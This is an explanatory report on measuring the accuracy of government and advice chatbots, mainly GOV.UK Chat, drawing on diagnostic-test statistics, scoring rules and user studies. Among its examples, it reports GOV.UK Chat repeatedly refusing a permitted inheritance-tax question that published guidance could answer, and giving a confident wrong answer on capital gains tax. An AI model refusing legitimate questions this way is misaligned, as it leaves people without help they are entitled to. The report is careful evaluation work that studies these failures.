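A harsher rule, called "intention to diagnose", counts every inconclusive result as a missed illness if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if the patient is well. Schütz's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, which built on a 2012 BMJ paper with Schlattmann and Dewey, applied this rule to CT scans of the heart's arteries. Across 26 studies with 2,298 patients, sensitivity fell from 98.2 to 92.7 percent. A later meta-analysis, *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease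 using computed tomography angiography*, used the same rule.

In *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) object that the rule of counting missing results as errors makes tests look worse than they are. They simulated studies in which a tenth of the results went missing at random. Leaving those results out gave almost exactly the true sensitivity and specificity, while counting them as errors gave values about 12 percent too low. Their objection is sound if the missing results would have been right as often as the rest, which may be true of scans that fail for technical reasons. It doesn't hold for a chatbot that withholds doubtful answers, because those answers would have been wrong more often than the others.

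### The curve of error rate against answer rate

Selective answering means answering only some questions, usually those on which the system is most confident. The idea is older than chatbots: *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should reject a case instead of labelling it. Typically, the system computes a confidence score for each answer and gives the answer only if the score passes a threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses two standard measures of the result, which researchers call coverage and selective risk:

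answer rate = (correct answers + wrong answers) ÷ all questions

error rate = wrong answers ÷ (correct answers + wrong answers)

Each threshold gives an error rate and an answer rate, and plotting the first against the second for all thresholds gives a curve. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off, in which a more selective system can make fewer errors but answers fewer queries.

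In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000 in-scope questions. It is highly confident on 500 of them and right on 98 percent of those. On the next 300 it is right 90 percent of the time, on the next 100 it is right 70 percent of the time, and on the last 100, where its confidence is lowest, it is right 40 percent of the time. The deployer can choose among four thresholds:

| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy of answers given | Questions with a correct answer |
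|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 870 | 130 | 87% | 87% |
| 900 | 830 | 70 | 92% | 83% |
| 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| 500 | 490 | 10 | 98% | 49% |

The strictest threshold raises reported accuracy from 87 to 98 percent but reduces the number of questions answered correctly from 870 to 490. Every row uses the same underlying model.

Real models show the same pattern. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested selective answering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the best of the confidence scores tested, 37.5 percent of the system's answers were wrong when it answered 80 percent of the questions, and 25.7 percent were wrong when it answered half. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 50 to 37 percent.

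The gain in accuracy depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score were unrelated to correctness, a stricter threshold would reduce the number of answers without changing accuracy. The same researchers had a small model, Qwen-7B, answer 80 percent of a set of science questions. Its error rate was 37 percent when the score was based on the probability of the answer's words, and 27 percent when the score came from the model checking its own answers.

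Accuracy figures for two chatbots are hard to compare unless both answer about the same share of questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts one system's threshold for answering until its answer rate matches the other's before comparing error rates. GDS says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than consumer assistants on government questions, but it has not published the answer rates. If the assistants attempted every question and GOV.UK Chat declined 12 percent, part of its lead could come from skipping hard questions.

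### Refusals, clarifying questions and blocked inputs

Some refusals protect the user from a wrong answer. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that explains tax to people who can't afford an adviser, tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes how LITRG asked whether capital gains tax is due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot answered that no tax would arise, but the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due. A refusal would have been better. GOV.UK Chat's developers also prefer a refusal when the guidance doesn't cover a question. In those cases, the deployer should count a refusal as correct but report it separately from accurate answers, because the user still left without an answer.

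Other refusals fail the user. Ruby Flanagan of Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and it declined to answer. On her third attempt, it said its response had not met the content guidelines and suggested rephrasing. She then asked how to reduce the estate's value for inheritance tax purposes, and it declined again. GOV.UK publishes the rules on tax-free gifts, so the chatbot could have answered at least part of the question. A refusal like this should count as an unanswered in-scope question, but the deployer will find such cases only if graders check a sample of refusals as well as answers. The deployer must also decide whether to count refused questions or unmet needs, since Flanagan had several questions refused but only one need.

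A chatbot may also refuse questions for reasons unrelated to confidence. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and at first it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including those about the 2020 election. Within two days it had stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The withheld answers had been correct, so the change lowered the answer rate without removing errors.

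A chatbot can also reply with a clarifying question, which is neither an answer nor a refusal. LITRG told GOV.UK Chat about a pension of £33,000 and asked whether the heating payment had to be paid back. The reply began with "No", but the charge applies to total income above £35,000, and the user might have had other income. The chatbot should have asked about that first. Government designers who reviewed 200 real question-answer pairs put clarifying questions first on their list of improvements in alphagov's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*. GDS added them after the web pilot, but has not said whether a clarifying question counts as an answer in the 88 percent. Evaluators should score the exchange by how it ends, as correct or wrong if the user gets an answer and as unanswered if the user gives up.

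Blocked inputs never reach the model that writes the answers. GOV.UK Chat, for example, rejects a question that contains a phone number and tells the user why. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the tool, the system stores a question only after it passes this check, so graders can't review the rejected ones. The deployer can still count them and record how many users try again successfully. A user who succeeds should count once, by the final result, and a user who gives up should count as unanswered if the question was in scope. The same applies to the very short questions that Canada's AI Answers blocked. The answer rate should exclude attempts to trick the system, of which GDS counted 508 in its two pilots.

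### Should a refusal count as an error?

Refusals can be counted as errors because they leave the user without an answer. This rule also prevents a deployer from improving its score by having the chatbot decline hard questions. However, it treats a refusal as being as bad as a false answer. A user who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere, while one who wrongly believes that no tax is due may not find out until a penalty arrives. The rule also rewards guessing, because a guess might be right but a refusal always counts as wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, says this kind of scoring encourages developers to build models that attempt every question.

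Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), scores correct answers, incorrect answers and refusals separately. The main index runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, incorrect ones lower it and refusals leave it unchanged, so a score of zero means as many incorrect answers as correct ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a more general rule, in which the penalty for a wrong answer can be larger or smaller than the reward for a right one. The table applies four scoring rules to the invented chatbot above, with each rule's best result in bold.

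| Scoring rule | 1,000 answered | 900 answered | 800 answered | 500 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave refusals out | 87 | 92 | 95 | **98** |
| Count refusals as errors | **87** | 83 | 76 | 49 |
| Subtract 1 for each wrong answer, 0 for a refusal | 74 | **76** | 72 | 48 |
| Subtract 3 for each wrong answer, 0 for a refusal | 48 | 62 | **64** | 46 |

The chatbot scores highest with a threshold that lets it answer everything if refusals count as errors, including the 100 questions on which it is wrong more often than right, but with one that lets it answer only half the questions if refusals are left out. For advice on tax or benefits, a rule that penalises wrong answers more than refusals is easier to defend than either, but the size of the penalty is a judgement about harm. If a deployer publishes the numbers of correct, wrong and unanswered questions, readers can apply their own penalty.

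AA-Omniscience also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis defines as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. In an April 2026 snapshot, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17 percent, while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, with correct answers to 57 percent of all questions. A rate of 17 percent doesn't mean that 17 percent of the answers given were wrong. When the invented chatbot answers 800 questions, it gives 40 wrong answers and declines 200 questions. Its hallucination rate is therefore 40 out of 240, or about 17 percent, but only 5 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that never declines has a rate of 100 percent if it makes even one mistake.

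*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 general-purpose models on questions about British public services that software had generated from GOV.UK pages. It measured factual accuracy and the frequency of refusals separately, and found that the models seldom declined to answer. The ODI, the London institute where some of the researchers work, concluded that "no advice is better than bad advice" for such questions.

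## What counts as a correct answer?

Before anyone can mark an answer right or wrong, the deployer has to decide what the answer must achieve. It could set any of four standards, listed here from the easiest to meet to the hardest:

1. Source text. The answer matches the document it came from.
2. Rule in force. The answer matches the law or policy that applies on the day.
3. Personal circumstances. The answer is right for the person who asked.
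4. Action. The person who reads the answer goes on to do the right thing.

A checker can compare an answer with its source in a few minutes by reading one web page. To find out what people did after getting the answer, a deployer has to follow up with them or run an experiment, which is why few headline figures include what people did.

### One tax question under all four standards

British pensioners get a yearly payment towards their heating, worth between £100 and £300 in most of the UK in 2025. The tax authority, HMRC, now takes it back from most people with an income above £35,000. When LITRG asked about repaying it on a pension of £33,000, GOV.UK Chat's answer began with "No" and only further down suggested checking whether the user's income was over the threshold. A pensioner who also earns £2,500 a year in taxable savings interest has an income of £35,500 and would probably have to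 repay, so reading only the first line would mislead them.

That first line matches the source text. According to the GOV.UK page *If your income is over £35,000*, HMRC takes the payment back if a person's total income is above £35,000, and £33,000 is below that. A strict grader might object that the page refers to total income while the question mentions only a pension, but a grader who compares the numbers would pass the answer.

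The answer also matches the rule in force. HMRC's *PAYE14020*, a page in its staff manual, gives the same threshold. It also lists exemptions that the public page leaves out, for people who received Pension Credit, Universal Credit or one of three other benefits in a set week in September. These exemptions don't affect this answer, but they would affect others. For example, "Everyone with an income above £35,000 has to pay it back" matches the public page but is false for someone who received Pension Credit that week and then went over £35,000 by drawing a taxable sum from a pension pot in January.

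The answer fails once the grader considers the pensioner's circumstances. The interest brings the pensioner's taxable income to £35,500, and HMRC takes back the whole payment because the charge has no taper. The table shows five invented people who might type the same question. Their incomes follow the definition in LITRG's *Winter fuel payment charge* (2026), and none of them receives an exempting benefit.

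| What else is true of the person | Taxable income | Must repay? | "No" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £33,000 | No | Right |
| £2,500 interest from an ordinary savings account | £35,500 | Yes | Wrong |
| £2,500 interest from a cash ISA, a tax-free account | £33,000 | No | Right |
| A state pension of £12,000 on top of the £33,000 | £45,000 | Yes | Wrong |
| A spouse with an income of £50,000 | £33,000 | No | Right |

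A chatbot could serve all five by asking for their total taxable income, or by making its "No" conditional on that income. In a similar example from the Open Data Institute's tests of general-purpose models, Qwen3-32B told a small charity to follow the standard deadline for Self Assessment tax returns without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines which return it must file and when.

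Whether the answer leads to the right action depends on how the pensioner pays tax. Most people who don't file a tax return don't need to do anything, because HMRC adjusts their tax code and collects the money from their pension or wages. For them, a wrong "No" means an unexpected deduction of about £17 a month on a £200 payment. Someone who files on paper has to enter the payment on the return, and may leave it off after reading "No".

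A correct answer can also lead to the wrong action. LITRG warns that scammers pose as HMRC to demand repayment. A pensioner who reads "Yes, you have to pay it back" and then gets a text with a payment link might use the link. A safer answer would add that HMRC collects the money through the tax system and never asks for it by text or email.

### GOV.UK Chat's rule

The Government Digital Service (GDS) counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard of published GOV.UK content, so a partial answer gets no credit. GDS has not published the list of standards, but if they cover clarity and style as well as facts, an assessor could fail a true answer for poor wording.

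The rule is lenient because a published page is written for everybody. The public page on the heating payment counts as published content but omits the exemptions, so an answer that repeats it could pass while omitting them too. A page also does not have to say how a rule applies to a particular reader, which is what a user who asks "do I need to?" wants to know. The official record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, describes the answers as "quick, personalised". A user could therefore reasonably take "No" to mean "not you", even though GDS could say that GOV.UK Chat does not give personal advice and that users should check the linked guidance.

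It is hard to guess how GDS's assessors would have marked the answer about the £33,000 pension. A content designer would be unlikely to publish a flat "No" for readers whose total income is unknown. But the answer included the right threshold, an instruction to check it and a link to the correct guidance.

### Groundedness and correctness

An answer is grounded if it sticks to the passages that the chatbot retrieved. Developers value groundedness because it limits invention, but a grounded answer can be wrong and an ungrounded one can be right. Suppose the system has retrieved only the public page on the heating payment:

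| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "Your partner's income does not count." | "Everyone with an income above £35,000 has to pay it back." |
| Not grounded | "You are exempt if you received Pension Credit in the qualifying week." | "The charge rises gradually above £35,000." |

A groundedness check would pass the false statement in the top row and fail the true one in the bottom row. It would also pass an answer that faithfully summarises the wrong page, such as guidance for England when the user lives in Scotland.

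Groundedness is easier to check automatically than correctness, because an LLM judge needs only the answer and the retrieved passages, not knowledge of the law. The Government Digital Service's separate check for factual accuracy, against GOV.UK sources, can catch an answer drawn from the wrong page. It might also catch the missing exemptions, since HMRC's staff manual is on GOV.UK too, but only if the grader looks beyond the page the chatbot used. Neither check can find a mistake in GOV.UK's own content.

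A deployer that reports 98 percent groundedness has shown that its chatbot rarely says things its documents don't support. The chatbot's accuracy could be higher or lower than 98 percent, depending on whether it finds the relevant pages and whether those pages are correct.

### Accuracy and completeness

An answer can contain no false statement and still leave out something the user needs. Canada's national auditor measured how often this happens with human advisers. For Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors phoned the tax agency's staff with general questions and scored accuracy and completeness separately:

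| Topic | Accurate | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

On benefits and business taxes, the accuracy and completeness scores differ by 23 points. If every complete answer was also accurate, about four in ten of the accurate answers on those topics left something out. An agency could report 56 percent for its benefits advice if it counted only accuracy, but would have to report 33 percent for the same calls if it also required completeness.

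The agency's own evaluators gave a single rating for accuracy and completeness together. In a sample of recorded business-tax calls, they rated every call accurate and complete. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada reviewed the same calls and rated 90 percent accurate but only 50 percent complete. For benefits calls, it agreed with the agency that 80 percent were accurate, but found 60 percent complete. The evaluators had mostly missed omissions rather than false statements, probably because noticing an omission requires knowing what the full answer should contain.

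Completeness is also harder to define. GDS counts a response as complete if it includes "all necessary details", but which details are necessary depends on the user. In the heating example, the pensioner needs to know that savings interest counts. Someone who files a paper tax return also needs to know what to enter on it, but that detail would distract someone who doesn't file one. An answer that covered every case would be as long as the guidance it was meant to replace. The Open Data Institute criticised Claude 4.5 Haiku for this kind of answer, which may be accurate but gives the user too much unrelated information.

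### Partial credit and "serious errors only"

A deployer can raise or lower its headline figure substantially by changing how it counts answers that are neither perfect nor badly wrong. In a hypothetical example, a team checks 100 answers and finds that 70 are right and complete, 15 are right but omit something minor, 10 contain a minor error and 5 contain a serious one.

| What counts as correct | Headline figure |
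|---|---|
| Right and complete | 70% |
| Half a point for a minor omission or a minor error | 82.5% |
| No false statement | 85% |
| No serious error | 95% |

A deployer can honestly report any of the four figures if it publishes the definition too. The 95 percent figure is useful to a manager who wants to know how often the chatbot could do real harm, but most readers would take "95 percent accurate" to mean that 95 answers were right. Some companies advertise only their rate of serious errors, as Pieces, an American maker of clinical software, did with its "severe hallucination rate".

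Someone also has to decide which errors are serious. A wrong "No" about the heating payment can cost a pensioner up to £300. One grader may call that minor, while another may call it serious for a pensioner with little to spare. If graders decide this after seeing the answers, they can move borderline cases into the minor group without noticing. Agreeing on written definitions with examples before the test makes this less likely.

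When a conversation contains several answers, its score also depends on how partial credit is given. The Canadian auditors found a call that an evaluator had marked as accurate after assessing only one of the agent's responses, although the others were incorrect. If the agent gave five answers and only the assessed one was right, the call would be 100 percent accurate by the evaluator's method and 20 percent accurate if each answer were counted. It would fail under a rule that every answer must be right.

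Grading claim by claim is another form of partial credit, and it can reward padding. If a chatbot adds five true but irrelevant claims to an answer that got four out of five right, the share of correct claims rises from 80 to 90 percent, although the false claim is still there. This may partly explain why factual accuracy fell when the Open Data Institute's researchers pushed models to be brief. The institute attributes the fall to models not giving GOV.UK priority over other sources.

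### When the reference standard is wrong

Mistakes in the reference standard can raise or lower the reported accuracy figure. Suppose a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, so its true accuracy is 90 percent, but the reference is wrong on 50 of the 1,000. If the chatbot was right on those 50, the grader marks them wrong and measures 85 percent. If the chatbot made the same mistakes as the reference, the grader marks them right and measures 95 percent.

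Mistakes that the chatbot and the reference share are more dangerous for a deployer, because the results don't reveal them. When the two disagree, someone can investigate and may find the error. Shared mistakes are likely when both draw on the same source. For example, if the public page about the heating payment leaves out the exemptions and a specialist writes the ideal answer from it, both that answer and the chatbot's will lack them. The chatbot can also influence the reference directly, for instance if the doctor whose diagnosis is treated as correct has already read the AI's notes.

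Reference answers also go out of date. In July 2024 the British government restricted the heating payment to pensioners on means-tested benefits, and in June 2025 it announced that all pensioners would get it again, with the new charge on incomes above £35,000. A chatbot that gave the current rule would now be marked wrong against a reference answer written in the winter of 2024, while one still relying on a page from that winter would be marked correct.

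Large test sets are especially vulnerable to errors in the expected answers because people can check only a small part of each set. For the CitizenQuery benchmark, Majithia and colleagues had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write 22,066 questions and expected answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. Three people reviewed the same 100 pairs twice, which is under half a percent of the set. The researchers used these reviews and other early results to improve the instructions for generating the rest, so the checks may have improved the other pairs too. But the published account gives no error rate for the expected answers, and the researchers expect some of them to become outdated as policies change.

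### How often do experts agree?

Specialists often disagree about whether an answer is right, especially if it is incomplete. The share of answers on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who pass almost everything will agree most of the time even if they mark at random. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is defined as:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

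A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here two experts mark the same 100 answers:

| | Expert B: correct | Expert B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: correct | 84 | 6 |
| Expert A: incorrect | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 answers, so observed agreement is 0.88. Each passes 90 percent of the answers. If they did so at random, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, for a chance agreement of 0.82:

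kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Each expert alone would report that the chatbot is 90 percent accurate, but they mostly failed different answers. Of the 16 answers that at least one expert failed, both failed only 4. Accuracy is 96 percent if the deployer counts an answer as correct when either expert passes it, and 84 percent if both must pass it.

Kappa depends on the share of answers that pass. If the same two experts agreed on 88 of 100 answers but each passed only half, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.76. When a chatbot makes few errors, kappa can be low even if the experts are careful, but a low kappa still means that their marks are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Experts can also have a high kappa and both be wrong, since they may have learned the same outdated rule.

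Researchers also use kappa to compare an AI system with an expert. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven language models on 39,375 cases from a Greek hospital, where doctors had sorted patients by urgency. The best models chose the same level as the doctor in 61.7 percent of cases, with a weighted kappa of about 0.47. Weighted kappa treats a disagreement of several levels as worse than one of a single level, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.33 above. The study calls the 61.7 percent "raw accuracy", but it measures agreement with the emergency doctors on duty, who may have misjudged some patients.

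### From a correct answer to a correct decision

The best-known test of whether correct answers lead people to correct decisions comes from medicine. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford released *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. The team first gave the scenarios directly to the models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Then it asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some used one of the models, and a control group used whatever else they liked, mostly search engines.

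*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) recounts that the models alone identified the condition in 94.9 percent of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, more than 40 percent of the people who used search engines got the condition right. The gap between the models alone and people using them was much smaller for the choice of action, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care. The models alone were right a little over 56 percent of the time and people using them about 44 percent. A deployer that tested only the models' diagnoses would have overstated its users' success by 60 points, while one that tested only the models' advice on what to do would have overstated it by about 12.

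The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the gap to both users and models. People didn't know which details the model needed, and the models mixed good and bad suggestions that users couldn't tell apart. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One told GPT-4o about "the worst headache ever", which had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised seeking emergency care. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. Science News reports that some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

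The participants acted out a written scenario, and someone who really had the headache might describe it better or worse. The models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. Better medical knowledge could hardly have closed the gap, because the models already scored 95 percent without users, but newer models may be better at asking for missing details. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with current models and human users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer models on 60 medical cases without human participants and found that the format of the test affected the score. The models chose an acceptable level of urgency in 78.7 percent of cases when they replied to ordinary prose in their own words, and in 84.4 percent when they had to pick a lettered option.

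*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment on benefits advice, did include people. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the American benefit for buying groceries. Of these, 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the share of correct ones from 53 to 100 percent.

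| Accuracy of the suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Good suggestions helped a great deal, unlike in the Oxford study, probably in part because the caseworkers didn't have to describe a problem to the chatbot and could simply accept the option it suggested. But once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80 percent, caseworkers gained little from further improvements, because they didn't always follow correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, they reached 65 percent accuracy even when every suggestion was right. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds on questions that caseworkers without a chatbot found easy. An adviser who relied on a current model would still see wrong suggestions often. The leading model scored 77 percent in October 2026 on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a separate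 test about food stamps.

These results mean that raising a chatbot's accuracy from, say, 88 to 98 percent may improve users' decisions by only a few percentage points. Helping users recognise which answers to trust might achieve more. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some early users believed the chatbot's answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. After the team redesigned the warnings, just under 80 percent of research participants understood that the answers could contain mistakes.

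### The ladder from accuracy to outcome

Medical researchers have long separated a test's accuracy from its benefit to patients. Fryback and Thornbury set out six levels for judging scans in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991). They argued that success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the levels above. The table adds a possible equivalent for chatbots.

| Level | For a scan | For an advice chatbot |
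|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The image is sharp | The system works and finds relevant pages |
| 2. Accuracy | The reading is right | The answer is right |
| 3. Thinking | The doctor changes the diagnosis | The user understands the rule |
| 4. Decision | The doctor changes the treatment | The user claims, pays or sees a doctor |
| 5. Outcome | The patient's health improves | The user gets the right money or care |
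| 6. Society | The benefits justify the cost | The service is worth its cost to the public |

A headline accuracy figure is a level 2 measure, whether the deployer checks answers against the source text, the rule in force or the user's circumstances. The Oxford and Los Angeles experiments covered level 3 and part of level 4, because participants said what they would do but did not have to do it. Correct answers are necessary for a service to help its users overall, but not for every user to get the right outcome. HMRC will collect the right amount from many pensioners who got a wrong answer, but a chatbot can't improve people's tax affairs in general if most of its answers are wrong.

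Trials at level 5 are rare and expensive. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one from Kenya, in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with AI help and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with AI help, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that any benefit is probably modest. The model advised trained staff rather than patients, so the result doesn't directly apply to a public chatbot.

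The Government Digital Service (GDS) has some evidence from the levels above accuracy. In a follow-up survey of the app's users, 73 percent found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64 percent were satisfied with it, but a user who has been misled may also be satisfied. GDS also ran 99 remote usability tests during the web pilot, giving each participant five timed tasks. Tests like these could show how often people reach the right conclusion with the chatbot's help, but GDS's post does not give the success rate.

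## Which answers were checked?

Experts' time is expensive, so a deployer usually has them grade only some of its chatbot's answers. In GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, the Government Digital Service scored under 5 percent of question-answer pairs by hand. If a deployer picks the answers at random, the accuracy of the graded answers is a fair estimate for the rest. But if right answers are more or less likely to be picked than wrong ones, the estimate will be off, however carefully the experts grade. Medical researchers call this problem partial verification.

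### Partial verification in medicine

The definitive test for a disease is often invasive or risky, so doctors give it mainly to patients who already seem ill. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a scan used to check whether oesophageal cancer has spread. Doctors can take a tissue sample where the scan shows a bright spot, but when the scan is clear, they don't know where to take one.

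When few patients with clear scans have the definitive test, the results include few of the patients whose disease the scan missed, which makes sensitivity look too high. Many healthy patients with clear scans are also missing, which makes specificity look too low. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of a heart scan in which sensitivity was 98 percent and specificity 13 percent among patients who had the definitive test. After a statistical correction, the values were 65 and 67 percent.

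That correction comes from a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. It applies the rate of disease among the checked patients in each group to the whole group:

estimated ill in a group = patients in the group × (ill among those checked ÷ number checked)

In an invented example, doctors check most patients who test positive but only a tenth of those who test negative:

| Test result | Patients | Checked | Ill among the checked | Estimated ill in the group |
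|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 200 | 180 | 90 | 100 |
| Negative | 800 | 80 | 4 | 40 |

Among checked patients, the test was positive for 90 of the 94 who were ill, a sensitivity of 96 percent. It was negative for 76 of the 166 who were healthy, a specificity of 46 percent. With the correction, sensitivity is 100 out of 140, or 71 percent, and specificity is 760 out of 860, or 88 percent.

The method assumes that, within each recorded group, the choice of whom to check is unrelated to who is ill. Here, the 80 checked patients with negative results have to resemble the other 720. If doctors chose them because they looked unwell, the true number of missed illnesses is below 40. Researchers can also adjust for other recorded details, such as age or symptoms. But as de Groot and colleagues point out, researchers can't tell from the study's own data whether something unrecorded influenced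 the choice. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* found 48 correction methods and classified them partly by whether they rely on this assumption.

### Weighting the checked answers

The same correction works for a chatbot if the deployer records which group each answer belongs to. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers. It is highly confident in 8,000, of which 95 percent are correct, and less confident in 2,000, of which 60 percent are correct. Its true accuracy is therefore 88 percent. Reviewers check 900 answers from the first group and 100 from the second:

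| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers checked | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct among the checked | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Share checked | 11.25% | 5% | 10% |
| Weight (1 ÷ share checked) | 8.89 | 20 | |
| Estimated correct (correct × weight) | 7,600 | 1,200 | 8,800 |

A deployer that pools the checked answers will report 91.5 percent accuracy. This is too high because high-confidence answers make up 90 percent of the reviewers' sample but only 80 percent of all answers. The deployer can correct the figure with inverse-probability weighting, which the Tirschenreuth researchers used for their blood samples. Each checked high-confidence answer then counts as about 9 answers and each low-confidence one as 20, which gives an accuracy of 88 percent.

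Weighting fails if reviewers never check one of the groups, because the share checked is then zero and 1 ÷ 0 has no value. If all 1,000 checks went to high-confidence answers, the deployer would find 95 percent correct and know nothing about the other 2,000. Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 76 percent, if all of those were wrong, to 96 percent, if all were right. The deployer can narrow that range only by checking some of those answers or making an assumption about them.

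A group with very few checks is nearly as bad. If reviewers checked only five low-confidence answers, each would represent 400 answers, and changing one mark would move the overall figure by 4 points. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found the medical corrections unreliable when there were few false negatives (ill patients whom the test missed).

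Reviewers can also distort the result by choosing which answers to check within a group. Suppose they pick the 100 shortest low-confidence answers, and 80 of those are correct. The weighted figure becomes 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80, or 92 percent, and nothing in the data shows that it is wrong. The deployer can prevent this by having software draw answers at random within each group.

### How deployers choose answers to check

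Random selection takes planning, whereas complaints and flagged answers arrive by themselves. Each convenient source of answers is likely to push the accuracy of the checked group in a particular direction:

| Answers checked | Likely error in the figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by users | Either way | It depends on whether pleased or annoyed users rate more often |
| Complained about or passed to staff | Too low | Something had usually gone wrong |
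| Flagged by software | Too low, if the flags work | The software looks for doubtful answers |
| Easy to grade | Too high | Questions with one short, published answer are also easier for the chatbot |

Discrepant review, which re-examines only the cases where two sources disagree, is selective too.

The reported accuracy can instead be too high if the deployer assumes that every answer outside the checked group is correct. Suppose 1,200 of the same 10,000 answers are wrong, so the true accuracy is 88 percent, and users complain about 60 of the wrong answers and 40 of the correct ones. A deployer that graded only those 100 answers would find 40 percent correct. If it treated the 60 confirmed mistakes as the only mistakes among the 10,000 answers, it would report an accuracy of 99.4 percent.

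### Why silence doesn't mean an answer was right

Cancer researchers have a similar problem with people who never receive a diagnosis. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010) explain in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* that investigators in many screening trials assume a participant is healthy unless someone finds a cancer during the study. In one breast cancer trial they cite, both screening tests missed 81 of the 335 cancers, and so did the usual year of follow-up. The investigators found those 81 only because they had planned further follow-up. Without it, they would have counted nearly a quarter of the women with cancer as healthy.

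Chatbot users can't complain about errors they haven't noticed. Someone who has to pay a tax penalty may not connect it with the chatbot's advice, and someone wrongly told that they can't claim a benefit may never find out. A low complaint rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, especially where mistakes take a long time to surface.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Few users rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used an internal coding chatbot at Google. Over nine weeks, they rated about 200 of some 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6 percent. Developers can often tell whether an answer is wrong by running the code, which a person asking about a pension can't do.

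The same researchers used software to classify the mood of users' next messages. They found negative feeling in about 7 percent of turns and positive feeling in about 1 percent. This method captures many more reactions, but mainly from annoyed users. The researchers warn that a user can be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with a plausible wrong one.

Other studies also suggest that satisfaction is a poor guide to correctness. In an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators were satisfied with some answers that offered no concrete solution, and the researchers suggest that the density of the text impressed them. When the Government Digital Service simulated faster replies from GOV.UK Chat, satisfaction rose,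 although speed doesn't make an answer more accurate. According to the public-sector magazine GPSJ, most people liked the first trial of GOV.UK Chat despite its problems with accuracy.

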